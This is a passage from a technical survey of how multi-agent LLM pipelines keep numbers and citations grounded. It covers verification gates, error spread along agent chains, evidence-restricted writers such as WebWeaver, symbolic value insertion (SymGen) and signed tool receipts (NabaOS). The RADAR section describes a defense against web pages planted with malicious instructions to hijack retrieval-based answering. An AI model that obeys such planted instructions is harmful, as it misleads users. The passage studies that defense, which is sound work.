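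The overlap is expected because the three checks are copies of the same program, and a number it can't parse at one handoff will probably also cause it to fail at the next. The two detectors in the first experiment were more complementary. On the Researcher's text, the number matcher missed 8.1% of the errors and the judge missed 28.0%. If those misses were independent, both detectors would miss 2.3% of the errors, which matches the observed share. Two different checks at one handoff might therefore work better than the same check at three, though Singh and Pawar did not test that combination as a gate.

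### What the gates compared the numbers with

A number matcher's usefulness depends on the reference values it checks against. Singh and Pawar list three sources of these values for the first experiment: FinanceBench's expert answers, the supporting passages from the filings, and the Researcher's text before the script altered it. They do not list sources for the gates, which they describe only as matching against reference values.

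A deployed pipeline would have no expert answers, since it runs to produce the answers, and no error-free copy of the Researcher's text. When a real Researcher misreads a filing, the mistake is in the original text, and a matcher that treats that text as correct will approve the mistake. The planted errors were easier in this respect because the script added them after the Researcher had written the text.

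A deployed pipeline does have its trace, which includes the filings or database results that the tools returned. A gate that compared each number with these sources would catch values that a model had invented or miscopied. It would be less likely to catch last year's cost or a number from the wrong line of a table, because those numbers also appear in the filing. It would also flag a correct total, such as the 2,000 euros of unpaid invoices, unless it could sum the individual amounts.

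Singh and Pawar also did not test changes below 5%, and a matcher with a 2% tolerance can't detect errors smaller than 2%. The 16.2% survival rate therefore applies to numerical errors of at least 5% that a script inserted at one known point, checked against a reference that was probably better than most pipelines could supply.

### Whether errors grow along a chain

The number of planted errors in the text fell from stage to stage, so they did not multiply as the word "snowball" suggests, although the amount of analysis that depends on each error can grow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an error amplification factor, the error rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent on the same tasks. A value above 1 means that dividing the work adds errors. Singh and Pawar's study had no single-agent version for comparison, so its data can't be used to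 calculate this factor or to show that four agents are worse than one.

Other experiments disagree about how well a false claim survives. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of agents that exchange messages over several rounds. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it. They model the probability s_i that agent i has adopted it as

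$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j \in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here N(i) is the set of agents whose messages reach agent i, β is the chance of adopting the claim from one of them in a round, and δ is the chance of dropping it. The best fit for a layered chain was β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, so agents nearly always adopted the claim and almost never dropped it. Average adoption reached 92% in the chain and 100% in groups where one central agent relayed the messages.

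A June 2026 study of 500 short chains found the opposite tendency. Its agents answered questions on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, and each later agent revised the earlier answers. The study scored hallucination from 0 to 1 by comparing claims with reference facts and asking a judge model about them. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Across handoffs, agents corrected 35.2% of the hallucinated claims they received, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse.

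Some of that improvement reflects which model came last. The study's averages imply that the main runs always used GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, so each change of position was also a change of model. In reordered runs, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, and those that ended with Llama finished at 0.263 and 0.271. Even the worst of these results, 0.338, is below GPT-5.3's average of 0.418 as the opening agent, so revision probably helped somewhat. However, factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 as later agents removed some correct details.

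The results probably differ because the agents had different information. In the June study, every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and could recognize a mistake about photosynthesis from parametric memory. Singh and Pawar's Analyst saw one message and had no independent source for Boeing's costs. Additional agents can correct errors they are able to recognize, but they need access to the evidence to check private or recent figures.

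### Structured handoffs

Gates inspect free text after a model has written it. A pipeline could instead pass structured data, so that the next stage receives the database rows rather than a model's summary of them. Singh and Pawar leave this to future work. They point to *CaveAgent* (2026), in which agents can share live program objects instead of messages, but that paper demonstrates the multi-agent version only with case studies.

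Walia (2026) makes the most direct comparison, using *BatchDAG*, a system that answers questions about sales meetings and is in commercial use at Walia's company. Walia ran 12 questions through two versions, one that passed rows of JSON (a standard text format for structured data) between steps and one that passed prose summaries. The JSON version produced an average of 10.9 unsupported claims per question, 27% fewer than the prose version's 14.9. With only 12 questions, a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.107). The two versions tied on quality for nine questions, and the JSON version scored higher on the other three.

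Even if the effect is real, the format may not be the cause. The prose version needed 39.5 model calls per question, compared with 25.4 for the JSON version, and every summary was another chance for a model to drop or invent something. JSON may help only because code can pass it along without a model rewriting it.

A stronger model may also benefit less from structure. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), 13 people played a game in which they ran errands for patients in a hospital-like building, then wrote notes for a successor. A pipeline converted the notes and the game's event log into typed facts, marked conflicts between them and had a model write a report from these facts. A direct version gave the same model the raw notes and log. The researchers estimated how much effort a successor would waste on false information. With GPT-4.1-mini, the median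 was 45.67 units for the structured pipeline and 180 for the direct version. With GPT-5.6-terra, the direct version did at least as well as the structured pipeline.

Weak models may not be able to produce structured output. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters wrote malformed JSON 30% to 40% of the time. The pipeline passed the broken fragments to the next agent as plain text, and that agent lost track of the original question.

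Structuring a handoff does not make its contents correct either. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied what handoff summaries preserve. Summaries limited to 25 words nearly always kept the facts but often dropped their qualifications, including hedges such as "not confirmed" and restrictions on who may see something. A remark that the 800-euro invoice has no due date on record could be lost this way. Wang and colleagues then put the restrictions in a typed field that listed the permitted audience. None of 48 outputs leaked private information when the list was correct, but 44 did when it was corrupted.

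Structure does give code something to check. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had a model break each user request into separate requirements, each with a verbatim quotation and a condition that a program could test. On the same runs with Qwen3-8B, the program caught 78.7% of the decisions that violated a requirement, and a language-model checker with the same information caught 59.0%. The remaining violations disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's list of requirements, which was sometimes wrong, with a correct one.

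## Limiting what the writing stage can see: WebWeaver

The agents in the financial pipeline had too little evidence because each saw only the previous agent's text, but a writing model can also have too much. A research report may draw on more than a hundred web pages, and a model given all of them at once can miss the relevant passage or put a fact in the wrong section. *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose writer retrieves only the evidence for the section it is working on.

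### From search to outline to draft

WebWeaver has two agents, a planner and a writer. When the planner runs a search, a helper model picks promising results by title and snippet and reads those pages. For each page, it writes a short summary that goes back to the planner and an extract of quotations and data that goes into an evidence bank under an identifier such as id_3. The planner then drafts an outline and lists the identifiers of the relevant evidence under each heading. It keeps searching and revising until it judges the outline complete.

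In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, an average run took about 16 search steps and saved 112 pages. The bank held about 67,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 600 per page, so it mostly contained extracts rather than whole pages.

The writer works through the outline in order. For each section, it requests evidence by identifier, reasons about what comes back, and writes the text with citation tags. The program then replaces that evidence with a placeholder. In the paper's worked example, a question about Parkinson's disease, the outline lists ten sources for a scale that grades the disease's stages. The writer retrieves those ten and drafts the passage, and the program removes them from its context before it starts the next passage.

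| In view while the writer drafts a section | Out of view |
|---|---|
| The question and the whole outline | The planner's searches and page summaries |
| The extracts it retrieved for this section | The extracts for other sections |
| The sections it has already written | The extracts behind those sections |

An accounts assistant built this way could report on fifty customers while reading only one customer's invoices at a time, which would make it harder to assign an invoice to the wrong customer. But if it wrote "2,000 euros overdue" in an early section, that text would stay in its context after the invoices were removed, and a later section could repeat it.

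The outline also contains claims without the evidence for them. The Parkinson's report opens with a summary of emergency signs and life after brain surgery, but the writer had retrieved only the ten sources on disease stages when it wrote that summary. The content must have come from the outline's headings, some of which state facts, or from the model's memory. The writer chooses which identifiers to request, and Li and colleagues describe no check that stops it from writing about material it has not retrieved.

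### What the writer can still add

Removing text from the context does not remove what the model learned in training. In one sentence of the sample report, the citation tag covers only the words "Loss of sense of smell (anosmia)", and the claim that this occurs in approximately 90% of patients falls outside it. A reader would probably assume that the source covers the whole sentence. The published trace does not show the retrieved extracts, so nobody can tell from the paper whether the 90% figure came from the extract or from training. The report's next paragraph attributes constipation in Parkinson's patients to changes in the nerves of the gut, also without a citation.

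Letting code insert the values, as SymGen does, would deal with the percentage but not with the explanation.

### How the benchmark scores citations

The main test was DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that experts wrote in 22 fields. Its citation score, FACT, uses a judge model to decide whether each cited page supports the claim attached to it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that pass this check, and effective citations is the average number that pass per report.

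Claims without a citation do not count. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) separates two measures that make the omission visible. Let E be all the claims in a report, E_cited those with a citation, and S those that the evidence supports:

$$\text{citation faithfulness} = \frac{|S \cap E_{\text{cited}}|}{|E_{\text{cited}}|} \qquad \text{claim groundedness} = \frac{|S|}{|E|}$$

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 50 of them. If the sources support 45 of those 50, the report's citation faithfulness is 90%. If nothing supports the other 50 claims, its claim groundedness is 45%. FACT's citation accuracy resembles citation faithfulness, so the 90% figure about loss of smell would not affect the score if the judge took the tag literally.

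FACT can also be too strict. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that it checks each citation separately, so a claim that correctly combines two sources can fail against both. The paper also notes that redundant citations can raise the score without making a report more informative. A successor benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II, replaces FACT with a measure of how accurately and fully a report retrieves the relevant facts.

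Such benchmarks also do not check whether a cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. Invented addresses should be less of a problem for WebWeaver, because a program can check the identifiers its writer cites against the bank.

### Citation accuracy and the section-by-section test

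Li and colleagues ran the same design with four models:

| Model | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.37% | 200.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.25% | 166.73 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 66.14% | 64.88 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.00% | 26.74 |

Google's and OpenAI's research products scored 78.30% and 75.01% on the same leaderboard. WebWeaver scored much higher than both when it used Claude, but with the smallest model, three out of four citations failed. Restricting the context apparently does little to help a model that cannot follow the procedure. After Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 6,400 recorded planning and writing runs, its accuracy rose to 85.90%.

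A system can also score high without an evidence bank. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports 94% for Claude with ordinary search on the same benchmark. That result and WebWeaver's 93% may come from different Claude models and from reports of very different length, but the comparison makes it hard to credit WebWeaver's score to its design alone.

The best evidence for the restriction is an ablation in which Li and colleagues compared the normal writer with one that also wrote in several steps but had the entire evidence bank in its context. Citation accuracy was 86.73% for the writer that saw everything and 93.37% for the restricted one, which cut the share of failed citations by about half. On a second benchmark, DeepResearchGym, a judge model's score for how well the report supports its claims rose from 90.95 to 98.73 out of 100. Ratings for insight and readability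 also rose.

This is the only figure among the systems in this section that comes close to isolating the effect of what the writer can see. It doesn't fully do so, because the restricted writer also produced a substantially longer report and had a separate retrieval and reasoning step before each section. The comparison covers one model, with a single figure for each version. It also covers only cited claims, so it can't show whether the restricted writer added more or fewer facts from memory.

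The other ablation concerns the planner. Over three rounds of revision, a judge's score for how well the outline was tied to evidence rose from 51.2 to 73.6 on DeepResearchGym. The writer depends on the outline for its sources, so any gaps in the outline's evidence limit what the writer can use.

### Successors in 2026

*DeepSurvey* (2026), a system for writing literature surveys, assigns evidence more strictly than WebWeaver. It gives each writing unit a fixed set of papers. Unlike WebWeaver, it also checks the citations against that set after every paragraph, and if it finds an error, the model rewrites the paragraph, given a record of what went wrong.

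*A Tale of Two Graphs* presents DualGraph, which stores its findings in a knowledge graph and its outline in a second graph. Its citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench is 90.51%, slightly below WebWeaver's best. A version without the knowledge graph scored almost as high, so the graph seems to help more with finding evidence than with citing it.

Scores on other tests are lower. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system reached 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they nearly always linked to working, relevant pages, but that those pages supported the claims much less often. Searching more deeply made unsupported claims more common. That fits Li and colleagues' argument that extra material in the context does harm, although the study did not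 test a writing stage with restricted context.

None of these scores separates the writer's own errors from errors in the material it received. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes a method in which annotators compare each sentence of a report with exactly what the writer received: the plan, the researchers' one-page notes and a numbered list of verified sources. If a sentence matches a mistaken note, they count it as faithful writing and attribute the error to the researcher.

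### A separate writing call in a company registry

Some pipelines separate writing from research mainly to control the form of the answer. Capozzi and Helbing (2026) describe one such system in *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis*. It answers questions about Swiss companies from seven million official notices, stored as a graph of companies, people and events. One model call classifies the question and decides which tools are available. Up to four more calls query the database, and a last call writes the answer.

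A state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states, inspects the results after each tool call. It then adds an instruction to the model's context:

| State | What the writer must do |
|---|---|
| Several companies or people match | List them all in a table and ask which one the user means |
| One match | Write a profile and offer its network or its history |
| Network already shown | Suggest the history, or a text search if the user has seen both |
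| History already shown | Suggest the network, or a text search if the user has seen both |
| Text search | Present what the search of the original notices found |

The state machine can steer the next search, but it filters out little of what earlier searches returned. The writing call receives the retrieved records, the trace of the current turn, the earlier conversation and, if the user has selected a company, its identifier. This is much more than WebWeaver's writer sees, and it includes any earlier mistakes. In one test conversation, the agent treated a company in liquidation as a second company connected to the first. The next answer relied on that mistake and overstated the number of connected companies.

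The instruction also leaves the writer some freedom. In a sample screen, the answer begins "Here are the top 10 crypto companies", although the database returned seven records and the answer mentions leaving out three of them.

On 60 questions with verified answers, the full system scored 0.83 out of 1 for correctness, against 0.26 for the best ordinary text search. Capozzi and Helbing removed the question classifier, the repeated queries and part of the graph in turn, and correctness dropped each time. They left the same test of the state machine to future work, so its contribution is unknown. Problems also remain after retrieval. The system found evidence that overlapped with the correct answer for 57 of the 60 questions, but gave a substantially correct answer for only 48 of those.

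A system can score high on faithfulness while rarely answering the question. On a second set of 300 questions, a plain keyword search had the highest score for faithfulness to the retrieved text, 0.975, but a relevance score of only 0.047. It made few unsupported claims because it mostly failed to answer. The full system scored 0.898 for faithfulness, about the same as a simpler search system at 0.905. The full system's advantage therefore lies in finding the right records, and there is no sign that its writer sticks to them more closely.

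### RADAR's writer and the vetted short answers

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, restrict the writer further. Their system protects search-based question answering against pages that an attacker has planted. A model first reads each retrieved page separately and writes a short answer from that page alone. A second model estimates how far each pair of answers agree or contradict each other. RADAR then chooses which answers to keep by minimizing

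$$E(y) = \sum_i \bigl[y_i F_i + (1-y_i)\,S_i\bigr] + \sum_{i<j} M_{ij}\,|y_i - y_j|$$

Here y_i is 1 if the system keeps answer i and 0 if it drops it. S_i is the penalty for dropping an answer, which is high when the answer agrees with many others and its page ranks near the top. F_i is the penalty for keeping an answer that contradicts the well-supported ones. M_ij is the agreement between answers i and j, so the last term penalizes keeping one and dropping the other. A final filter removes answers that resemble none of the rest. A "vetted" answer is therefore one that fits the majority, whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

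For questions that users ask repeatedly over time, from the second round onward the writer receives only the surviving short answers and, if it also survives, the previous round's answer. It never sees the pages. The prompt instructs it to use only this content and "Do NOT add, correct, question, or challenge any information in it". It must output only the answer. Because these are only instructions, the writer could still break them and draw on memory.

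With a malicious instruction planted in the top result of 50, RADAR answered 63.6% of questions correctly, compared with 12.4% for a pipeline that gave the model all the pages. Most of that gain could come from selecting the answers, and Chen and colleagues give no figure for the writing restriction alone. Without an attack, the full system scored 74.0% and a simpler version scored 54.1%. The two versions differ in their memory of the previous answer as well as in what the writer sees, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the restriction.

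The restriction reduces accuracy when the vetting goes wrong. Asked who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, RADAR named Maria Ressa but left out Dmitry Muratov, who shared it. Many pages described the winners unclearly, and some of the short answers drawn from them named only Ressa. Those answers formed the majority, so RADAR rejected the complete one. A writer with access to the pages, or one allowed to use its own knowledge, might have added Muratov. Reading every page separately is also slow. RADAR took 21 seconds for ten pages and 87 seconds for fifty, while the ordinary pipeline took 2 seconds in both cases.

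### What a summary loses: IterSynth

When a pipeline replaces its sources with a summary, every later step depends on what the summary kept. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that works this way throughout. One model alternates between the roles of planner and synthesizer. The planner receives only the question and the current summary, and either issues a search or gives the final answer. The synthesizer reads the new search results and rewrites the summary, after which the program discards the results.

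With IterSynth, the agent rarely fills its context before reaching an answer. In Wu and colleagues' tests on a hard search benchmark, fewer than 5% of IterSynth runs filled a 64,000-token context before answering, compared with at least 59% of runs by ordinary agents that keep everything. Using the method with Claude 4.5 Opus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 60.6% to 66.1%. These scores measure correct answers and do not show how many claims had support.

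Wu and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs and found two recurring patterns, though they do not say how common either was. In the first, the summary recorded two facts correctly but dropped the relation between them, and the planner drew the wrong conclusion. The invoice question could fail this way if a summary read "unpaid invoices of 1,200 and 800 euros, due date 3 November 2026". All three values are right, but the summary doesn't show which invoice the date belongs to, so a planner might treat both as overdue. Wu and colleagues suggest storing relations explicitly, which would make the record more like ToolGate's typed state than a paragraph of prose.

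In the second pattern, the search returned conflicting sources, and the synthesizer accepted one that looked authoritative but was wrong. Once the claim was in the summary, later rounds tended to search for material that confirmed it and to interpret correct evidence as if the claim were true. RADAR has a similar weakness. In one of its failures, a planted page outweighed the only page with the new correct answer, and the system then kept the old answer in its memory.

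Labels in the summary may not prevent this, because the same model assigns them. In IterSynth's worked example, the model begins to treat a premise of the question as evidence for the answer. The question describes an author who lectured at a private university. The search results do not name the university, but the model lists the detail under "Facts & Evidence Collected" and marks it partly verified because it fits the author's academic career.

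When Wu and colleagues replaced IterSynth's trained synthesizer, the model that writes the summary, with the untrained version of the same model, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 58.9% to 41.5%. They propose checking again when new evidence conflicts with the summary. This would require a new search, since IterSynth no longer has the original results. WebWeaver's writer can go back to the extracts in its bank, provided that the outline still points to the right ones.

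## Letting code insert the values: SymGen

WebWeaver's writer receives only the relevant evidence but still generates every number, so it can miscopy one or produce one from its training instead of the evidence. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) proposed symbolically grounded generation, or SymGen, in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*. The model writes the name of a data field wherever a value belongs, and a parser, which is ordinary code, replaces each name with the stored value.

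### From symbolic to rendered text

The method needs structured data, such as a database result, in which every field f has a value v:

$$d = \{(f_1, v_1), \ldots, (f_n, v_n)\}$$

Let V be the model's vocabulary and F the set of fields. An ordinary answer is a sequence drawn from V alone. A SymGen answer can mix words and fields:

$$\tilde{y} \in (\mathcal{V} \cup \mathcal{F})^*$$

The star means a sequence of any length. Rendering replaces each field in ỹ with its value and leaves the words alone. The model marks fields with double braces, a notation from the templating language Jinja. A good answer to the invoice question would look like this in symbolic form:

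```
{{ invoice1.amount }} euros fell due on {{ invoice1.due }} and is overdue.
Another {{ invoice2.amount }} euros is unpaid, with no due date on record.
```

The parser would render it as:

```
1,200 euros fell due on 3 November 2026 and is overdue.
Another 800 euros is unpaid, with no due date on record.
```

Readers can hover over "1,200" to see which field it came from. References can also contain arithmetic, so the model can write a reference to the sum of two fields without calculating it.

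Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tried two prompting methods. In the direct method, the model writes the symbolic text straight away. In the indirect method, it first writes ordinary prose and then converts it to symbolic text, which takes about twice as many tokens.

### What the parser guarantees

A reference to an existing field always renders as the value in the data, so the model can't turn 1,200 into 2,100 on the way. If the field doesn't exist, the reader sees "undefined" and not an invented number. The parser does not check anything else, and the answer can still go wrong in several ways:

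| The model writes | The reader sees | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `{{ invoice2.amount }} euros is overdue.` | 800 euros is overdue. | The model chose the wrong field. |
| `{{ invoice1.amount + invoice2.amount }} euros is overdue.` | 2,000 euros is overdue. | The sum is right, but nothing shows that the second invoice is overdue. |
| `2,100 euros is overdue.` | 2,100 euros is overdue. | The model typed a number instead of a reference. |

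*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) deals with numbers that the model types itself. The model is supposed to attach a claim identifier to each number, and the display code marks the number as verified only if it matches the stored claim. A number without an identifier appears unmarked. Solatorio proves that an invented number cannot get the mark this way, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the model will tag its numbers, and if it tags few of them, most will appear unmarked. The match also depends on the chosen tolerance. A rule that rounds to whole numbers would verify "6%" for a recorded growth rate of 5.7%.

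### The 2023 experiments

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They first asked whether writing in references makes the text worse. With GPT-4 and a few examples in the prompt, the scores were:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary text | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of fictional people | Word overlap with a reference text (BLEU) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
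| Reports on basketball games | Word overlap with a reference text (BLEU) | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| 32 questions about company finances | Acceptable answers | 87.5% | 87.5% | 93.8% |

Overall quality was roughly the same, but GPT-3.5's share of acceptable financial answers fell from 90.6% to 68.8%. In some failures, it referred to the right figures for several companies but then named the wrong company as the largest. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that the references made the comparison harder because the model was writing field names instead of the numbers.

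Another test used obituaries of 167 famous scientists, along with versions whose details contradicted what a model would remember. A model then answered questions from the finished obituaries. SymGen raised the share of correct answers from 69.1% to 71.8% without examples in the prompt, but lowered it from 79.3% to 78.6% with two examples. This is the paper's closest measure of unsupported claims, and it shows no consistent gain. The score also counts an omitted detail as a failure.

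Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball reports and judged 99.8% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.5% for GPT-4. A simple program that searched the data for each value after the report was written got only 35% and 46% right, because a game record has more than 600 fields and a number like 30 may appear in many of them.

In the human study, 60 people recruited online each checked four basketball reports against the statistics, two with hoverable references and two without. The researchers put an error in about half of the reports by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most two units. People took 1.98 minutes per report with the references and 2.50 without, about 20% less time, but were no better at telling whether a report contained an error. They felt more confident with the references (4.63 against 4.44 on a five-point scale).

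This combination is slightly worrying. The planted errors were all wrong-field errors, which hovering should expose better than any other kind because the label shows a different statistic from the one in the sentence. The study did not test false prose or typed numbers, where the references would help less.

### Copying is still unreliable

Newer models still miscopy text in their input, so having code insert the values can still help. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific papers, code and random key strings exactly. Three small open models succeeded in 51.9% of cases on average, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 56.0% of the contract cases. Typical errors were a single changed character, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a key, and stopping too early or too late. These rates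 do not apply to short values, such as a four-digit invoice amount, which are much easier to copy.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CopyGen, changes how the model picks each token. When the output has begun to follow a source passage, the program proposes the next stretch of that passage and computes a margin for each of its tokens:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = o_k[x_k] - \max_{v \neq x_k} o_k[v] + b_k$$

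Here x_k is the source's token at position k, o_k[v] is the model's score for token v, and b_k is a small learned correction. The program outputs the passage up to the first token whose margin is not positive. This raised the share of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%, and from 91.3% to 95.2% in models already trained on the tasks.

Cruder constraints did not work. Forcing the output to stay consistent with the source left the average at 51.6%, and always copying the longest match lowered it to 26.3%, because neither rule identifies where the requested passage starts and ends. SymGen avoids that problem when the data is already divided into fields, though the model must still pick the right field.

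### Exporting whole records

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, comes closest to isolating the effect of code insertion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to turn 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", into full bibliography entries. One version had only web search. Another searched DBLP, a database of computer-science publications, and wrote the entries itself from the results. In the last version, the model passed on only the record's key, and code fetched the entry and wrote it to a file. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

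| Outcome | Web search | Model writes the entry | Code exports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect entry | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Incomplete entry | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Corrupted entry | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

Code export made a large difference by removing omissions, mostly missing page numbers, volumes and identifiers. The corrupted entries, in which the model had changed an author's name or made up page numbers, had already disappeared once it had the database. Export did not stop the model from choosing the wrong paper, which is the equivalent of choosing the wrong field in SymGen. Some of those errors might disappear if the model could ask the user which paper they meant.

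### Fixing the claim as well as the number

Code that inserts numbers such as "1,200" could also insert words such as "overdue". In *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) have a model write small expressions that compute words such as "better" or "growing" from a table. An expression for the invoices could print "overdue" only when the due date has passed, and "no due date on record" when the field is empty.

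The difficulty then lies in writing the expression. GPT-4o wrote a correct expression in 74.9% of cases when it was given the text the expression should produce, and in 57.1% when it wasn't, which is closer to what a pipeline does when it writes a new answer. One expression fetched the running time of a model called LSTM from the row for LSTM2 and still gave the expected output. The researchers noticed the error only because they changed the data and ran the expression again.

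Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) leave less to the model in *Provenance Before Prose*. In their "claim-locked" reports on statistical results, code builds a list of permitted claims, each with its source, numbers, direction (an increase or a decrease) and the strongest wording allowed. Code also prints the numbers, and the model writes only the connecting sentences. For the invoices, the list would include "1,200 euros overdue" but not "2,000 euros overdue".

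They compared this with free writing and with a hybrid close to SymGen, in which the model chooses values for the slots of a template and code renders them:

| Measure | Free writing | Hybrid template | Claim-locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between runs on the numbers reported (brain-scan studies) | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Unsupported statements per excerpt, counted by reviewers (brain-scan studies) | 1.65 | 2.33 | 0.53 |
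| Reports that reversed the result (clinical trials) | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Harmful invented results (clinical trials) | about 5.9% | about 2.5% | none found |

The results in the hybrid column suggest that inserting numbers by code is not enough. The hybrid method reduced invented results, but its reports had more unsupported statements than free writing and reversed the findings about as often. In one brain-scan study, for example, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight people. A template can print that number correctly and still leave readers with the wrong conclusion, because only 8 connections differed after an adjustment for body mass index.

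The claim-locked figures should be discounted somewhat. The method produced no reversed results largely because code copied the direction already labelled in the dataset. The reviewers were members of the research team, although they did not know which method had produced each excerpt. The method also requires someone to define the permitted claims for each field of work, which is practical for a monthly report on invoices but much harder for open-ended questions.

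### Citations with valid pointers

Code can insert quotations too. *Anthropic's new Citations API* (Willison, 24 January 2025) describes one such interface, just after its launch. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the system splits each plain-text document into sentences, and the model writes pointers to them in a fixed format. Code turns each pointer into a document number, a range of characters and the exact text found there, so the model cannot misquote the passage. An earlier version of the documentation describes citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

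A valid pointer rules out references to sources that do not exist, but some claims may still have no pointer. The current documentation tells developers who extract data to check each field for a value and a citation, since the interface guarantees neither. It also warns that a prompt asking only for JSON may produce few or no citations.

There is little public evidence of the feature's effect. Anthropic (2025) reports that in its internal tests the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives. The launch announcement also includes two customer testimonials. In one, the chief executive of Endex, a financial software company, credits the feature with cutting "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two different problems, and the announcement includes no method for measuring it. The other testimonial, from Thomson Reuters,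 has no figures. None of this evidence shows how often the cited passages support the claims next to them.

A valid pointer need not support the sentence it is attached to, because the code checks only that the pointer leads to existing data. An assistant could write "the customer owes 2,000 euros in overdue invoices" and point to both invoice records. Both pointers would be valid and both quotations exact, but neither record shows that 800 euros of that total is overdue.

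*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, scores the validity of citations and their support for the claims separately. If I(c) is the set of sources cited for claim c and S is the store of retrieved passages, the score for valid citations is

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_c I(c) \cap \text{keys}(S)\right|}{\left|\bigcup_c I(c)\right|}$$

The invoice sentence would get the full score of 1. A judge model separately rates whether the cited text supports each claim fully (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). It should give the same sentence 0.5 at most.

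*SelfCite* (2025) gives a rough measure of the gap. Its models also cite numbered sentences, and a judge model scored whether those sentences supported the statements and whether each citation was relevant. The best version averaged 79.1 out of 100 on five sets of questions. The paper describes this result as very close to that of Anthropic's feature at the time. Current models may do better. The judge adds some error, because deciding whether a source supports a claim is hard to automate. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites a benchmark on which a GPT-3.5 trained for that task scored only about 80%.

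In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to name its sources from memory. In 6.2% of the examples, it cited the correct document but answered incorrectly.

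## Checking claims against signed tool records: NabaOS

SymGen and Anthropic's citation feature constrain the model while it writes. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a program that instead lets the model write freely and then compares its claims with a record of what the tools returned. Zero-knowledge proofs can show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output, but they take minutes per query. Basu also argues that they prove the wrong thing, because a model can run exactly as it should and still produce a false answer.

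### Receipts and labels

In NabaOS, the program that runs the tools (the runtime) also stores a receipt for each call. For the invoice question, the receipt might look like this:

```
id:            r-417
tool_name:     unpaid_invoices
input_hash:    SHA-256 of the query
output_hash:   SHA-256 of the raw result
result_count:  2
facts:         invoice 1: 1,200 euros, due 3 November 2026
               invoice 2: 800 euros, due date empty
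timestamp_ms, duration_ms, signature
```

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The signature is a code that the runtime computes from five of the fields with a secret key k:

$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{id} \mid \text{tool name} \mid \text{input hash} \mid \text{output hash} \mid \text{timestamp})$$

The model receives the raw result and the receipt's ID but never the key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that did not happen. The code that extracts the facts is specific to each tool, so somebody has to decide which fields matter.

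The signed string leaves out the result count and the facts, which the later checks rely on most. Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but under the published formula it would not. Signing the whole receipt would fix this. None of the planted errors involves tampering with a receipt, so the gap does not affect the test results, but the test also can't show that signatures help. Signatures matter when something other than the runtime could alter the log, and an unsigned log that only the runtime could write would have caught the same errors.

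A prompt tells the model to list its factual claims after the answer, each with a label and the ID of the receipt that supports it. The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classifies knowledge by its source:

| Label | Example | What the code checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | "Invoice 1 is for 1,200 euros." | The receipt exists and is valid, and its count and facts match the claim. |
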